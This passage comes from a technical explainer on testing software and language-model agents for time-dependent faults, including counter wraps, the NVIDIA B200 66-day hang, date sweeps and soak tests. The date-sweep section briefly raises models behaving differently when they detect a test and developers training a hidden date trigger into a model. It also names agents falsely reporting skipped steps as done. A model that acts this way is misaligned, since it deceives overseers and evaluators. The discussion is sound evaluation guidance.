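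$$2^{32} - 300 \times 1000 = 4{,}294{,}667{,}296$$

and wraps 300 seconds later. The system subtracts the starting value when it reports its uptime, so users see nothing unusual.

In *Re: 2.5.64 and jiffies wrap* (2003), Axboe questioned using the same starting value on 64-bit machines, where the full counter is nowhere near its limit, and reported that the patch stopped his 64-bit machine from booting. Andrew Morton, another Linux developer, had explained that the value was deliberate. Drivers often copy the tick count into a 32-bit variable, and that copy wraps after five minutes. The method had already exposed a storage adapter driver that mishandled this wrap, a fault that would otherwise have made 64-bit machines fail after 49 days.

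The retailer can do the same with its conversation number. A tester sets it to 32,760 in a copy of the database, holds ten conversations and then returns as one of the earlier customers. The tester has to return because the fault has no effect until the software looks up a customer's latest conversation. Starting the Patriot's clock at 100 hours would also have revealed its drift within minutes, because the error depended only on the value of the count.

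If testers can't set a counter's starting value, they can sometimes lower its limit or make it count faster. A script that holds ten conversations a second, with canned replies in place of the model, reaches conversation number 32,767 in 55 minutes. Lowering the limit is less faithful to real use. Testing an agent that drops its oldest notes at 1,500 tokens shows whether the rule for dropping notes is sound, but not how the model copes with 150,000 tokens of notes.

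The early wrap also misses some faults. In the thread *Re: 2.6.32.21 - uptime related crashes?* (2011), Linux developers discussed machines that crashed after about seven months of uptime. One developer suggested bringing back the early wrap to avoid waiting another seven months to reproduce the crash. Linux already wrapped the counter early by default, but this had not exposed whatever caused the crashes. An operating system keeps several clocks, and starting one near its limit does not make the others wrap early. A fault may also appear only if a certain operation is running when the counter wraps, and a server may still be loading its model five minutes after boot, when the early wrap happens. An operator can test for such faults by setting one test machine to start work within four minutes of booting.

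### Running under a false clock

A false clock returns a chosen date whenever a program reads the time. On Linux, the tool libfaketime does this for one program by loading its own versions of the time functions ahead of the standard ones. It can shift the date, freeze it or make time run faster. A tester can also change the date of an entire machine after disconnecting it from other systems and turning off the service that keeps its clock correct.

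Tests need to cover both the moment of change and the hours after it. A test that set the date to noon on 29 February and restarted everything would have found the Azure fault, but it would miss a program that goes wrong only when the date changes while it is running. A more thorough test starts the clock at 23:55 on 28 February, lets it run past midnight, and then starts new programs and creates new records.

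Some programs are unaffected by libfaketime because they get the time directly from the operating system instead of through the standard functions. Databases on other machines and the processors inside a GPU also have their own clocks. A test that shifts only the date doesn't shift any uptime counters. Linux time namespaces can shift the uptime that a group of programs reads without changing the date.

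Testing with a false clock can also cause failures that would never happen in real use. A machine set to January 2038 rejects its certificates and licences as expired, although by then someone would have renewed them. The tester therefore has to issue long-lived certificates before the test. Programs that cannot handle dates after 2038 may fail at that step, which is also a useful finding.

### Simulating the whole system

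In a simulation, the clock is a variable that the test program controls. Every part of the system reads the time from the simulator and registers when it next has something to do. Once all parts are waiting, the simulator moves the clock straight to the earliest of those times, so an idle night takes almost no time to run. The simulator also simulates the network and the disks, and it generates all random choices from one starting number, so an engineer can repeat a failed run exactly. The developers of FoundationDB, a database, are well known for testing this way.

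A model is hard to fit into such a scheme because its computation takes real time. A year of the retailer's service is 43,800 conversations. If the real model needs 30 seconds for each, simulating the year takes fifteen days, and a tester cannot simply split the work between machines if each conversation changes the memory file that the next one reads. With canned replies that take a hundredth of a second each, the year takes about seven minutes. Such a run can expose the conversation counter, the backup that clashes with a refund and the lost sofa note. It cannot expose faults in anything the simulator replaces, including the drivers, the GPUs and the model. Simulation is also hard to add later, because a single library that reads the real clock spoils the run.

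### Which dates to test

A few dates account for a large share of known calendar faults, and a tester can cover them in a day or two:

- **29 February 2028.** Programs that add a year to the date or assume 365 days in a year can fail here. The second kind may also fail on 31 December 2028, the 366th day of that year.
- **The last days of December and the first of January.** Dates without a year become ambiguous, and date codes such as the one in Microsoft Exchange jump. Some programs also mix up the calendar year with the year used for numbering weeks. Under the international standard, 1 January 2027 belongs to week 53 of 2026, so a program with this fault prints the wrong year.
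- **Clock changes.** In Britain, 01:30 does not exist on 28 March 2027 and happens twice on 31 October. A job set for that time may not run in March and may run twice in October.
- **19 January 2038, at 03:14:07 UTC.** A signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 reaches its limit at this moment. Programs that handle future dates meet the problem earlier, because a ten-year certificate issued on 20 January 2028 expires after the limit. A tester can try this today by creating a record that expires in 2040.

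The retailer would add its own dates to these, such as the end of its financial year and the first day of a sale.

### The 66-day hang in NVIDIA's B200 systems

Users of the B200, an NVIDIA GPU for large AI models, ran into an uptime limit that they had no way to list in advance. *NVIDIA GPU Driver Issue*, posted by tosh, summarises a report that the command nvidia-smi, which operators use to check their GPUs, hung indefinitely after about 66 days and 12 hours of uptime. The report, issue 971 on the site where NVIDIA publishes its driver code, involved machines running driver version 570.133.20 and Linux kernel 6.6.0.

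All computing jobs also began to fail on day 66 on a cluster of 256 B200 GPUs, according to a user quoted in the discussion tosh started. Restarting the cluster fixed the problem. Participants suspected NVLink, the connection over which GPUs exchange data directly, and thought a job on a single GPU might still run. One person who could have checked this had already switched the power off and on, and would have had to wait another 66 days.

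A contributor soon proposed a correction to the driver, with an explanation. One function in the driver calculated the time from the Linux tick counter. If that counter had 32 bits and advanced 750 times a second, it would wrap after

$$\frac{2^{32}}{750} \approx 5{,}726{,}623 \text{ seconds} \approx 66.3 \text{ days}$$

and every timeout in the driver would go wrong. The explanation sounds convincing and is almost certainly wrong.

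The tick rate is the weakest part. The kernel's configuration file, in a copy hosted by the Linux security project TOMOYO, offers four rates: 100, 250, 300 and 1,000 ticks a second. The default in version 6.19 is 250, according to Debian's *Kconfig.hz*. At these rates, a 32-bit counter wraps after 497, 199, 166 and 49.7 days respectively. Halving the periods, in case some program treated the count as a signed number, gives 249, 99, 83 and 25 days. None of these is close to 66 days. An operator could in principle build a kernel with a rate of 750, which would give about 66 days, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone had.

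The width is also wrong, because NVIDIA's published driver supports only 64-bit machines, where the tick counter has 64 bits and would take hundreds of millions of years to wrap at 750 ticks a second. A reviewer of the proposed correction pointed this out and added that the fault was not in that code. A 32-bit copy of the count elsewhere in the driver could still wrap, but because of the early wrap it would first do so five minutes after boot. Operators would probably have noticed trouble long before day 66, unless the fault needed a large job to be running at the time.

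The exact time of the failure is limited evidence of its cause. Readers of the discussion calculated that a rate of 750 per second gives 66 days, 6 hours and 43 minutes, more than five hours short of the reported 66 days and 12 hours. Late recording could explain the gap, since an operator records a hang on noticing it, which may be hours after it began. Another reader suggested that the software stored nanoseconds in a type of number that is exact only up to about 52 bits, but that limit comes after 52 days, so it doesn't fit. As with the 787, the period alone cannot identify the counter, and a round number like 750 makes the match look more meaningful than it is.

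NVIDIA later traced the fault to a counter inside the GPU. According to its release notes for a related system, the DGX B300, the counter is in the part of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) that manages NVLink. The counter adds up the time the chip has spent processing NVLink messages. After roughly 60 days or more of uptime, the scheduling of this processing goes wrong and the driver hangs. NVIDIA's *Improvements* notes for its GB200 systems describe a crash at about 67 days and attribute the repair to better "overflow handling". The contributor was right to suspect an overflow but looked in the wrong component.

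The fix for the B200 itself came with NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, and updating the GPUs takes about ten minutes. NVIDIA (2026) dates the matching release for the GB300 to 18 March 2026. The company has not published the counter's width or its unit of time. If it is an unsigned 32-bit counter, a hang at 66 days 12 hours implies that it advances about 747.5 times a second. A counter that totals processing time should grow faster on a busy chip than on an idle one, but the two precise times that users reported, 66 days 12 hours and 66 days 10 hours, are almost the same. Perhaps the chip spends a nearly constant share of its time on these tasks whatever the load, but two reports are too few to tell.

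Operators without the new firmware can reset the GPUs before the limit. Google Cloud, in *Known issues*, advises customers who rent B200 machines to do this at least once every 60 days. An operator who misses one 60-day reset passes the limit within a week. Resetting every 30 days would leave room for one missed reset, just as the FAA's rule for the 787 left room for one missed power-off.

### What only the supplier can test early

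NVIDIA's engineers could have set the counter close to its limit and watched it overflow, but the firmware gives customers no way to set the counter, and they cannot read its code. Setting a false time on the server would not have affected the counter, and a simulation would not have included it. For sealed components like this, the table row can list only a version number, a reset interval and the supplier's answers to a few questions. The most useful questions are how long the supplier has run a unit without a reset, which counters the unit contains, and which of them the supplier has tested at their limits.

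Remote services pose the same difficulty. If the retailer rents its model or payment system, it cannot move the provider's clock to 29 February, and the provider may restart its machines without the retailer knowing. The retailer can test its own side by replacing the service with a stand-in that returns an expired certificate, a date in the wrong year or no answer. This shows whether the agent can handle such a failure, but not when one will occur.

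A company with several servers can still get some warning of unknown uptime limits by starting one server three weeks before the others, giving it ordinary work and exempting it from routine restarts. That server then reaches every uptime limit three weeks before the rest. With unrepaired B200s, it would have hung on day 66, while the others were on day 45. The method fails if the leading server has newer firmware or lighter work than the others, and it gives no warning of faults triggered by a calendar date.

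## Testing whether a language model responds to the date it is given

A false system clock changes the date that the programs around a model read. The model itself receives the date only as text, so a tester can change it by editing one line of the input. A date sweep runs the same test many times, changing only that line. If the right answers do not depend on the date, any difference between the results for two dates comes from either the changed text or chance, and most of the tester's work is determining which.

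### How the date reaches the model

Many chat services include the current date in the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's text. The model's input therefore changes every midnight, even if the user sends the same words. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, demonstrated this by sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface. GPT-5 replied with the correct date. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his own instructions had not replaced the hidden ones.

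A company that runs a model on its own machines may also be supplying the date without knowing it. Every chat model comes with a template that arranges instructions and messages in the format used in training. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the templates for Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS insert the date, while the template for Alibaba's Qwen3 does not. Qwen3 still gave the current date when the researchers reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so the provider must have added the date.

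The hidden date can be wrong for part of each day. In August 2026 a developer working on Bogotá time described such a case in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. Attaching OpenAI's web search tool to a request added a date in UTC, even if the model never used the tool. At 22:39 local time on 13 August the model gave the date as the 14th, although the developer's instructions contained the local date and time, and rewording them did not help. Testing during office hours would not reveal the error, which would occur in Bogotá from seven every evening until midnight, and in Britain only in summer, between midnight and one in the morning. During that hour the retailer's agent might accept a return on day 31 as if it were day 30.

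Some services also insert a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data end. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply written as if from OpenAI confirmed this for GPT-4o mini. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users reported that GPT-5.4 received a cutoff of June 2024 and did not confirm facts from after that date, although one user had obtained news from as late as June 2025 without a web search.

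### The winter of 2023

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers and explaining tasks instead of doing them. One theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, and did the same when its system prompt gave a December date.

Lynch, a developer, tested the theory on GPT-4 Turbo. He ran the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that gave the month as May and 477 times with one that gave it as December. The replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5 per cent. According to a t-test, which compares two averages, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was less than one in four million.

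Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. According to van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. But he reportedly had only 80 replies for each month, a figure from BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*. Lynch's results imply that individual replies varied with a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 replies a month, the standard error of the difference is

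$$630 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{80}} \approx 100 \text{ characters}$$

and a test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss a real difference of 212 characters more than four times in ten. The objection to the t-test is also weaker than it sounds, because averages of 477 replies follow a bell curve closely even if the individual lengths do not.

The larger weakness in Lynch's test is that he tried only one task and two months, and did not compare the result with the effect of an irrelevant change to the prompt. He may have found a real response to the word "December" that had nothing to do with winter. OpenAI's first release of GPT-4 Turbo in November, before the complaints, is also a simpler explanation for them. OpenAI released an updated version in January 2024 that it intended to be less lazy, but *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, a benchmark report from the programming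 tool aider, found it lazier still. Fortune (2024) still repeated the seasonal theory in February, although Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* had already given the fairer verdict of "not proven".

### Every date in a year

In a much larger sweep, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine openly published models a system prompt with the current date and moved that date through 2024. The models took six sets of tests: three of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge), one of school mathematics (GSM8K), one of programming (HumanEval) and one of translation. According to a check with one of the nine models, no question depended on the date. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output. The paper reports 365 runs for each model and dataset, but 2024 had 366 days, so one date may be missing.

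The main results are the gaps between each model's best and worst dates:

| Test | Average gap | Largest gap | Largest gap as a number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.5 points | 6.1 points | 12 of 198 |
| GSM8K | 7.8 points | 14.4 points | About 19 of 132 |
| HumanEval | 4.8 points | 7.3 points | 12 of 164 |

In translation, the largest gap was 2.84 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 points. Asking Llama 3.1 (8B) to reason step by step on MMLU made its scores vary more from date to date.

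The figure of 132 GSM8K questions, a tenth of the set, is an inference. The paper lists all 1,319 questions, but eight of the nine models' gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, such as 9.85 per cent (13/132) and 12.88 per cent (17/132). The ninth, 14.42 per cent, is close to 19/132 but not an exact match. Most of the MMLU gaps likewise fit 285 questions, not the 14,042 listed. On a test that small, a couple of questions can change a ranking. Qwen3-Next led on MMLU with the date set to 26 June and GPT-OSS (120B) led with 27 June, but with no date in the prompt their scores were 0.7 points apart, or two questions in 285.

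### How much of the gap comes from the date

The difference between the best and worst of 365 scores is an extreme value, and it would be large even if each day's score varied only a little. If the scores scatter independently in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap is

$$E[\max - \min] \approx 5.9\,\sigma$$

The largest HumanEval gap, 7.32 points, then implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or two problems out of 164. The true figure may be nearer three problems, because the gap was only about four standard deviations for Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, where the paper allows a comparison. So on a typical date, a model solved perhaps two or three problems more or fewer than its average.

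Chance could explain much of even that variation. For mathematics, programming and translation, the models sampled their tokens at their usual temperature with a fixed seed, the number used to generate the random choices. A fixed seed makes each run repeatable, but it doesn't remove chance from a comparison between dates. Once a new date changes one token of the answer, the remaining random numbers are applied to a different text, so the rest of the answer is in effect a new random sample.

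Suppose a model solves 20 of the 132 GSM8K questions half the time and always gets the same result on the others. Its score then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 2.2 \text{ questions}$$

and over 365 fresh draws the expected gap is about 13 questions, or 10 points, even if the date has no influence on the model's ability. Running each date with several seeds would have separated the two effects. The result for step-by-step reasoning has the same weakness, because those answers also involved random draws, while the direct answers did not.

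The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the model's probabilities for the options and took the highest, so the changes in the answers came from the date. Answers changed mainly where the model was uncertain. Llama 3.1 (8B) gave an average probability of 42 per cent to answers that changed with the date and 84 per cent to answers that never changed. But Gemma 3 (4B), a small Google model, gave 89 per cent even to answers that changed, so a high probability doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

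They also compared the date with other influences on Llama 3.1 (8B), using the standard deviation of its MMLU accuracy as a percentage of the average:

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date, every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| System prompt, six wordings | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 0.52% |
| Type of GPU | 0.48% |

They conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware, but they tested only one model and only three to eight settings for each of those influences. A standard deviation estimated from three values can easily be wrong by half. The match between the date and the six wordings is more informative, because it suggests that changing the date acts like any other change of wording. In a preliminary test, changing the user's location in the prompt produced a similar amount of variation.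 Accuracy without a date also fell within the range for the dated prompts.

A dormant switch would instead change many answers in the same direction on one date, or on every date after a certain point, and rewording the prompt would not remove the change. Sanz-Guerrero's team found no date that was good or bad in general. Two models, or one model on two datasets, were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51 per cent of dates, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

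They also found no common trend over the year. The correlation between date and accuracy had a median of 0.02 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. Dates in the same month share most of their text, so the effective number of independent dates may be closer to 12 than 365. The largest of 27 correlations could then reach 0.53 by chance, although with 365 independent dates it would be about ten standard errors from zero, far too many for chance to explain. Repeating the test with new questions would show whether the model with the 0.53 correlation really had a seasonal pattern.

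The sweep also covered only one year and one date format, and did not measure safety-relevant behaviour. OpenAI supplies the date to GPT-5.1, so the team had to test it on real days, 3 to 9 December 2025. Scores varied by up to 4 points between days, while the two runs on each day gave the same score. But OpenAI could have changed its configuration between days, as Ristea and Mavroudis observed with other OpenAI model names, so the date may not have been the only difference.

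### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

All those dates lay within a year or two of the models' training data. A service that keeps a frozen model for longer has to give it dates further and further past that data, and the model may not use such dates consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two measures of the year a model treats as current. The declarative year is the one the model gives when asked what year it is. The associative year is the first year for which the model, continuing phrases such as "In 2019 there" and "In 2031 there", gives a present or future verb ("is", "are", "will") a higher probability than a past one ("was", "were").

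Across 13 models without chat training, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. These models had learned it from the huge number of sentences that combine a year with a verb. A consistent declarative year appeared only later, during chat training.

The two years also depend on different internal processes. In the model OLMo2-7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the internal activity at the last token of the year controlled the tense. When they replaced its value with the value from a sentence about another year, the verb usually changed to match. They found no such consistent location for the declarative year. When they switched off parts of the network, the parts that affected the answer varied with how they had phrased the question.

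The researchers then put "The current year is" followed by a target year in the system prompt, testing all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A one-billion-parameter model trained on prompts of this kind stated the target year in 94.6 per cent of cases, compared with 50.7 per cent for the same model without that training. The trained model's tenses implied the target year in only 1.7 per cent of cases, and the year they implied was always between 2019 and 2030.

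Larger models gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-9B stated every target year correctly, but its tenses matched in 1.1 per cent of cases. Qwen3.5-27B also stated every year correctly and matched in 53.3 per cent, the best result of any model tested. These figures count only exact matches, so a result one year out counted as a miss. Retraining the small model on data with all the years shifted moved the declarative year easily but brought the associative year to the target in only one of eight attempts. Editing the weights directly could move either year but not both together.

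Suppose the retailer is still using its frozen model in 2030, four years after the training data end. The system prompt contains the right date, and the model answers "2030" when asked for the year. It may still write that a sale in 2028 "will" take place. The gap between the current year and the end of the training data keeps growing, even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether the error extends from grammar to decisions, such as whether a guarantee that ended in 2028 has expired. A tester has to check such decisions directly, because a correct answer to "What year is it?" is poor evidence about them. Outdated knowledge is a separate problem, which even perfect use of the date would not solve.

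### Running a date sweep

Before changing any dates, the tester finds out which ones the model already receives. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the tester prints the complete input that the template produces. If another company hosts the model, the tester asks the model for the date with and without each tool attached, and again shortly before and after midnight.

If the provider adds a date that the customer cannot replace, a sweep gives the model two conflicting dates. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer described telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. Three gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date OpenAI had injected. A model may also infer from the conflict that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. The tester can then only repeat the test on successive real days, or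 sweep an openly published model and accept that the results may not apply to the provider's model.

The sweep should include the calendar dates already listed for software, along with the day before and after each, and the company's own important dates. It should also include dates just before and after the end of the model's training data, and at least one date in every future year when the company might still be using the model. About half the dates in the sweep should be ordinary ones chosen at random, to show how much the results vary when the date has no special significance. All dates should be in the format the live system uses.

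When the answer should never depend on the date, such as whether the agent may reveal a customer's address, the tester changes only the date in the prompt. If a case involves a time limit, the tester also moves the dates in the order records by the same number of days, so that the right answer stays the same. For example, a kettle bought 14 days before the date in the prompt should always qualify for a refund. Running that case on 3 January would have given the retailer a chance to find its missing year before launch.

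The tester needs to measure more than accuracy, because an agent could answer product questions equally well on every date but be more likely on some dates to disclose personal data, issue refunds without approval, or report a task as finished when it had skipped a step. The tester counts each of these behaviours separately, along with wrongful refusals.

For the retailer, a reasonable sweep might use 40 dates and 100 test cases, with each case run five times under different seeds, giving 500 replies per date. The control is a set of 40 prompts that all have the same date but differ in an irrelevant word, such as the branch name or "Today's date" in place of "Current date". The number of control prompts should equal the number of dates, because the gap between the best and worst results grows with the number of prompts. If results vary no more across the dates than across the controls, the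 sweep has found only ordinary sensitivity to wording.

The tester must also allow for the number of comparisons. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2 per cent of refunds on ordinary dates, or 10 in 500. By chance alone, about one date in twenty will have 16 or more wrongful refusals, so an alarm set at 16 would probably go off for about two of the 40 dates. The simplest correction divides the accepted 5 per cent risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons:

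$$\frac{0.05}{40} = 0.00125$$

This correction raises the alarm level to 22 refusals. If the tester measures five behaviours on every date, there are 200 comparisons and the level is higher still. The correction also makes small effects harder to detect. At 22, the sweep would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a date that tripled the refusal rate, but only about a 36 per cent chance of catching one that doubled it. More repeats would help, especially for serious behaviours that are normally very rare. The tester can use the control prompts to check whether 22 is high enough, because changes of wording add variation that this calculation leaves out.

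If the result for a date exceeds the alarm level, the tester retests that date with new cases and several date formats. A chance result will usually disappear, and an effect that occurs with "2028-02-29" but not with "29 February 2028" probably comes from the wording. If the effect persists in every format, the tester tries neighbouring dates to find where it begins and ends, then repeats the test on the whole system with a false clock, because a tool or a template may be the cause. A sweep covers only the dates it includes, so it can miss a date condition that developers deliberately trained into the model.

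## Running the serving software and agents for long periods

Sweeping through dates or forcing a counter to wrap early can find only the kinds of fault that a tester has thought of. A soak test, which is a long run under realistic load, can also reveal slow changes that nobody listed, such as leaked memory in the serving software or facts missing from an agent's notes. Changes in the serving software show up in measurements such as memory use, but changes in an agent usually show up only when someone asks it a question whose answer they already know.

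### Setting up a soak test

A light load may not trigger faults that need many simultaneous requests, and too heavy a load slows the system for reasons unrelated to running time. Testers therefore often raise the request rate until the number of requests completed per second stops increasing, then run the long test somewhat below that maximum. Cotroneo and Cukic used 85 per cent of the maximum in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, published in June 2026.

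The test program should send requests at a rate that doesn't depend on how quickly the server answers. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, a slowing server gets less work, which can hide the slowdown.

The tester records problems users would notice, such as slow responses and errors, along with measurements they would not see, such as memory use and the number of threads and open files. For finding leaks, the most useful figure is usually the memory that belongs to the serving process alone, because the machine's total includes other programs. Some measurements, such as bytes written since start-up, can only rise, so the tester converts them into rates before looking for a trend.

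A program's memory use also grows at first for harmless reasons, as caches fill and libraries load. In one of Cotroneo and Cukic's runs, memory use rose for the first few hours and then levelled off. A tester who included this warm-up in the measurement would have reported a much faster leak.

### Trend tests and readings that resemble each other

Suppose the retailer's engineers record a server's memory once an hour and get 510, 512, 511, 515, 516 and 518 MB. The Mann-Kendall test compares every reading with every later one, adding 1 if the later reading is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower:

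$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j - x_i)$$

Six readings make 15 pairs. Fourteen of them rise and one falls, so $S$ is 13. If the order of the readings were random, $S$ would average zero with variance

$$\frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{18} = \frac{6 \times 5 \times 17}{18} \approx 28.3$$

which is a standard deviation of about 5.3. A value as far from zero as 13 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

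The Theil-Sen slope estimates how fast memory use is growing. It is the median of the slopes between all 15 pairs of readings, which here is 1.5 MB an hour. A single extreme reading has little effect on $S$ or the Theil-Sen slope. If the last reading were 900 MB instead of 518, $S$ would still be 13 and the Theil-Sen slope would rise only to 2 MB an hour, while the slope of an ordinary least-squares line would jump from 1.6 to 56 MB an hour.

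The 2 per cent figure assumes independent readings, but a server's memory use at one moment is almost the same as it was five seconds earlier, which is called autocorrelation. Suppose memory use rises and falls by chance over several hours and happens to be higher in the afternoon than in the morning. A script that reads it every five seconds collects thousands of readings in each half of the day, so the test finds millions of rising pairs. They all come from one chance rise, but the test counts them as overwhelming evidence of a leak.

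If each reading depends only on the one before it, with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ readings carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. Cotroneo and Cukic read the memory of each process every five seconds for 36 hours, which makes 25,920 readings, and found a correlation of about 0.99. The effective number is then only 130, and a test that ignored the correlation would understate its standard errors by a factor of 14. A trend that seemed to be 14 standard errors from zero would really be one standard error away, which is very weak evidence. The correction is also sensitive, because a correlation of 0.999 would leave just 13 effective readings. Reading the memory more often barely helps, since the extra readings repeat what the others already show.

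As in a date sweep, more comparisons produce more false positives. At a 5 per cent threshold, about 200 tests (34 indicators in six runs) would produce about ten false trends in a system with no aging. Cotroneo and Cukic corrected for the number of tests and for the autocorrelation. They also reported a trend only if the Mann-Kendall test detected it and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Theil-Sen slope excluded zero.

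### Six runs of 36 hours

Cotroneo and Cukic ran one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, under different serving software on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. They mainly tested vLLM, a widely used open-source program. They ran its older core, V0, and its newer one, V1, both alone and inside Triton, a general server program from NVIDIA. For comparison, they used a simple server built with PyTorch, a standard AI library, that handles one request at a time. They ran this server twice, once under a light load and once overloaded, when it dropped 15.6 per cent of requests.

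The process's private memory grew in every run:

| Serving software | Growth per hour | Growth over 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 alone | 1.8 KB | 1 MB |
| vLLM V1 in Triton | 5.9 KB | 4 MB |
| vLLM V0 alone | 13 KB | 9 MB |
| PyTorch, overloaded | 31 KB | 22 MB |
| PyTorch, light load | 103 KB | 72 MB |
| vLLM V0 in Triton | 157 KB | 110 MB |

Users would not have noticed any of this, because response times, completed requests and errors stayed level almost everywhere. The main exception was vLLM V1 alone, where the median response time rose by about 5 milliseconds an hour, adding 0.18 seconds over the run to a median of about 8 seconds. Its output per second also rose slightly during the run, whereas aging would be expected to lower it. If the rise in response time continued for 30 days, it would add 3.6 seconds, so a longer run would be worthwhile.

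The growth rates differ almost ninetyfold, although every server ran the same model weights. A leak in any part that all the servers share could hardly exceed the smallest rate, 1.8 KB an hour, so most of the growth in the other runs must have come from the software around the model.

It is harder to tell which software is responsible. V0 leaked about 7 times as fast as V1 when running alone and 27 times as fast inside Triton. But the four vLLM runs used three releases, because recent ones no longer offer V0, so other changes between releases may explain part of the difference.

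The light-load run served about a quarter as many requests as the overloaded one but leaked three times as fast. Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that the growth depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. But they ran each load only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the gap. Under light load, the server also reserved another 127 MB of address space every hour. Reserving address space uses no physical memory, and 36 hours was too short to tell whether this growth would eventually cause problems.

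GPU memory showed no trend in any run. This does not rule out a leak in vLLM, because vLLM reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, and a leak inside that reserve would not change the total.

### Projecting a short test to a month

The last column of the table multiplies each hourly rate by 720 hours. For the fastest leak,

$$157 \text{ KB} \times 24 \times 30 = 113{,}040 \text{ KB} \approx 110 \text{ MB}$$

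At that rate, a server with 10 GB of spare memory would take more than seven years to run out. Operators don't need to worry about such a leak as long as the rate stays the same.

The rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for V0 in Triton is 33 to 228 KB an hour, or roughly 23 to 160 MB in 30 days. For V1 alone it is 0.7 to 23.8 KB an hour, and the upper end is 13 times the estimate. Cotroneo and Cukic ran each configuration only once, so the intervals describe variation within a single run, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ.

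Memory under V0 in Triton also grew in steps, staying level for long periods and then jumping by several megabytes. At 157 KB an hour, the growth over 36 hours comes to less than 6 MB, so the estimate may be based on only a few jumps. A month might contain many more jumps than projected, or hardly any. Cotroneo and Cukic consider this the leak most likely to grow without limit, but they did not find its cause.

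A short test also misses any effect that begins later, such as the B200 hang, which only a run 44 times as long would have caught. A soak test should last at least as long as the longest period the live system will run without a restart. Longer tests also measure steady leaks more precisely. If the background variation stays the same, doubling the length of the test cuts the uncertainty in the leak rate by a factor of nearly three.

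### Aging in programs that language models write

The tools an agent uses are often small web services, and developers increasingly have language models write them. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) tested four JavaScript services produced with the code generator Bolt, running each under load for 50 hours. The server's memory use rose in all four runs, and it rose fastest, by 38 MB an hour, with a service that managed passwords for credit cards.

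Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*. It covered the same four kinds of service in three languages, using Bolt to generate the JavaScript programs, ChatGPT the Python and Gemini the Rust. Over 48 hours, memory use rose significantly for 11 of the 12 programs, by 1.3 to 4.4 MB an hour. The highest rate would add about 3 GB in 30 days on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Response times and throughput got worse for some programs but not others.

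The JavaScript credit card service grew by 1.9 MB an hour in this second test, a twentieth of the earlier rate. Bolt had written a new program, and the interval between requests was ten times as long. Either change could explain the difference, so a leak measured in one generated program is weak evidence about the next program or about the same one under another load.

Both studies used the Mann-Kendall test but describe no correction for autocorrelation, so "11 of 12" is weaker evidence than it appears. They also measured memory for the whole machine, so other software may have caused part of the growth. A run with the server idle would have shown how much. The slowest growth in the second test, 0.4 MB an hour for the Rust image converter, suggests that any steady background growth was small.

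Code review found plausible causes. The Python and Rust versions of the credit card service kept a table in memory and never deleted entries from it. The test used only a limited set of card and phone numbers, so the table may have stopped growing early. Real customers would keep adding entries, so the leak could be worse than the test showed. The JavaScript image converter could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed.

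Human-written code has such faults too. The 2026 team also tested three human-written Python services with similar purposes, and their memory use grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as that of the generated Python versions. The services were not exact equivalents, so the comparison does not show that generated code ages more slowly, but it gives no sign that generated code ages faster.

### Chips that begin to give wrong results

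After months of use, some chips start to make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A model's scores can then change even though its weights haven't, because the chip multiplies those weights incorrectly.

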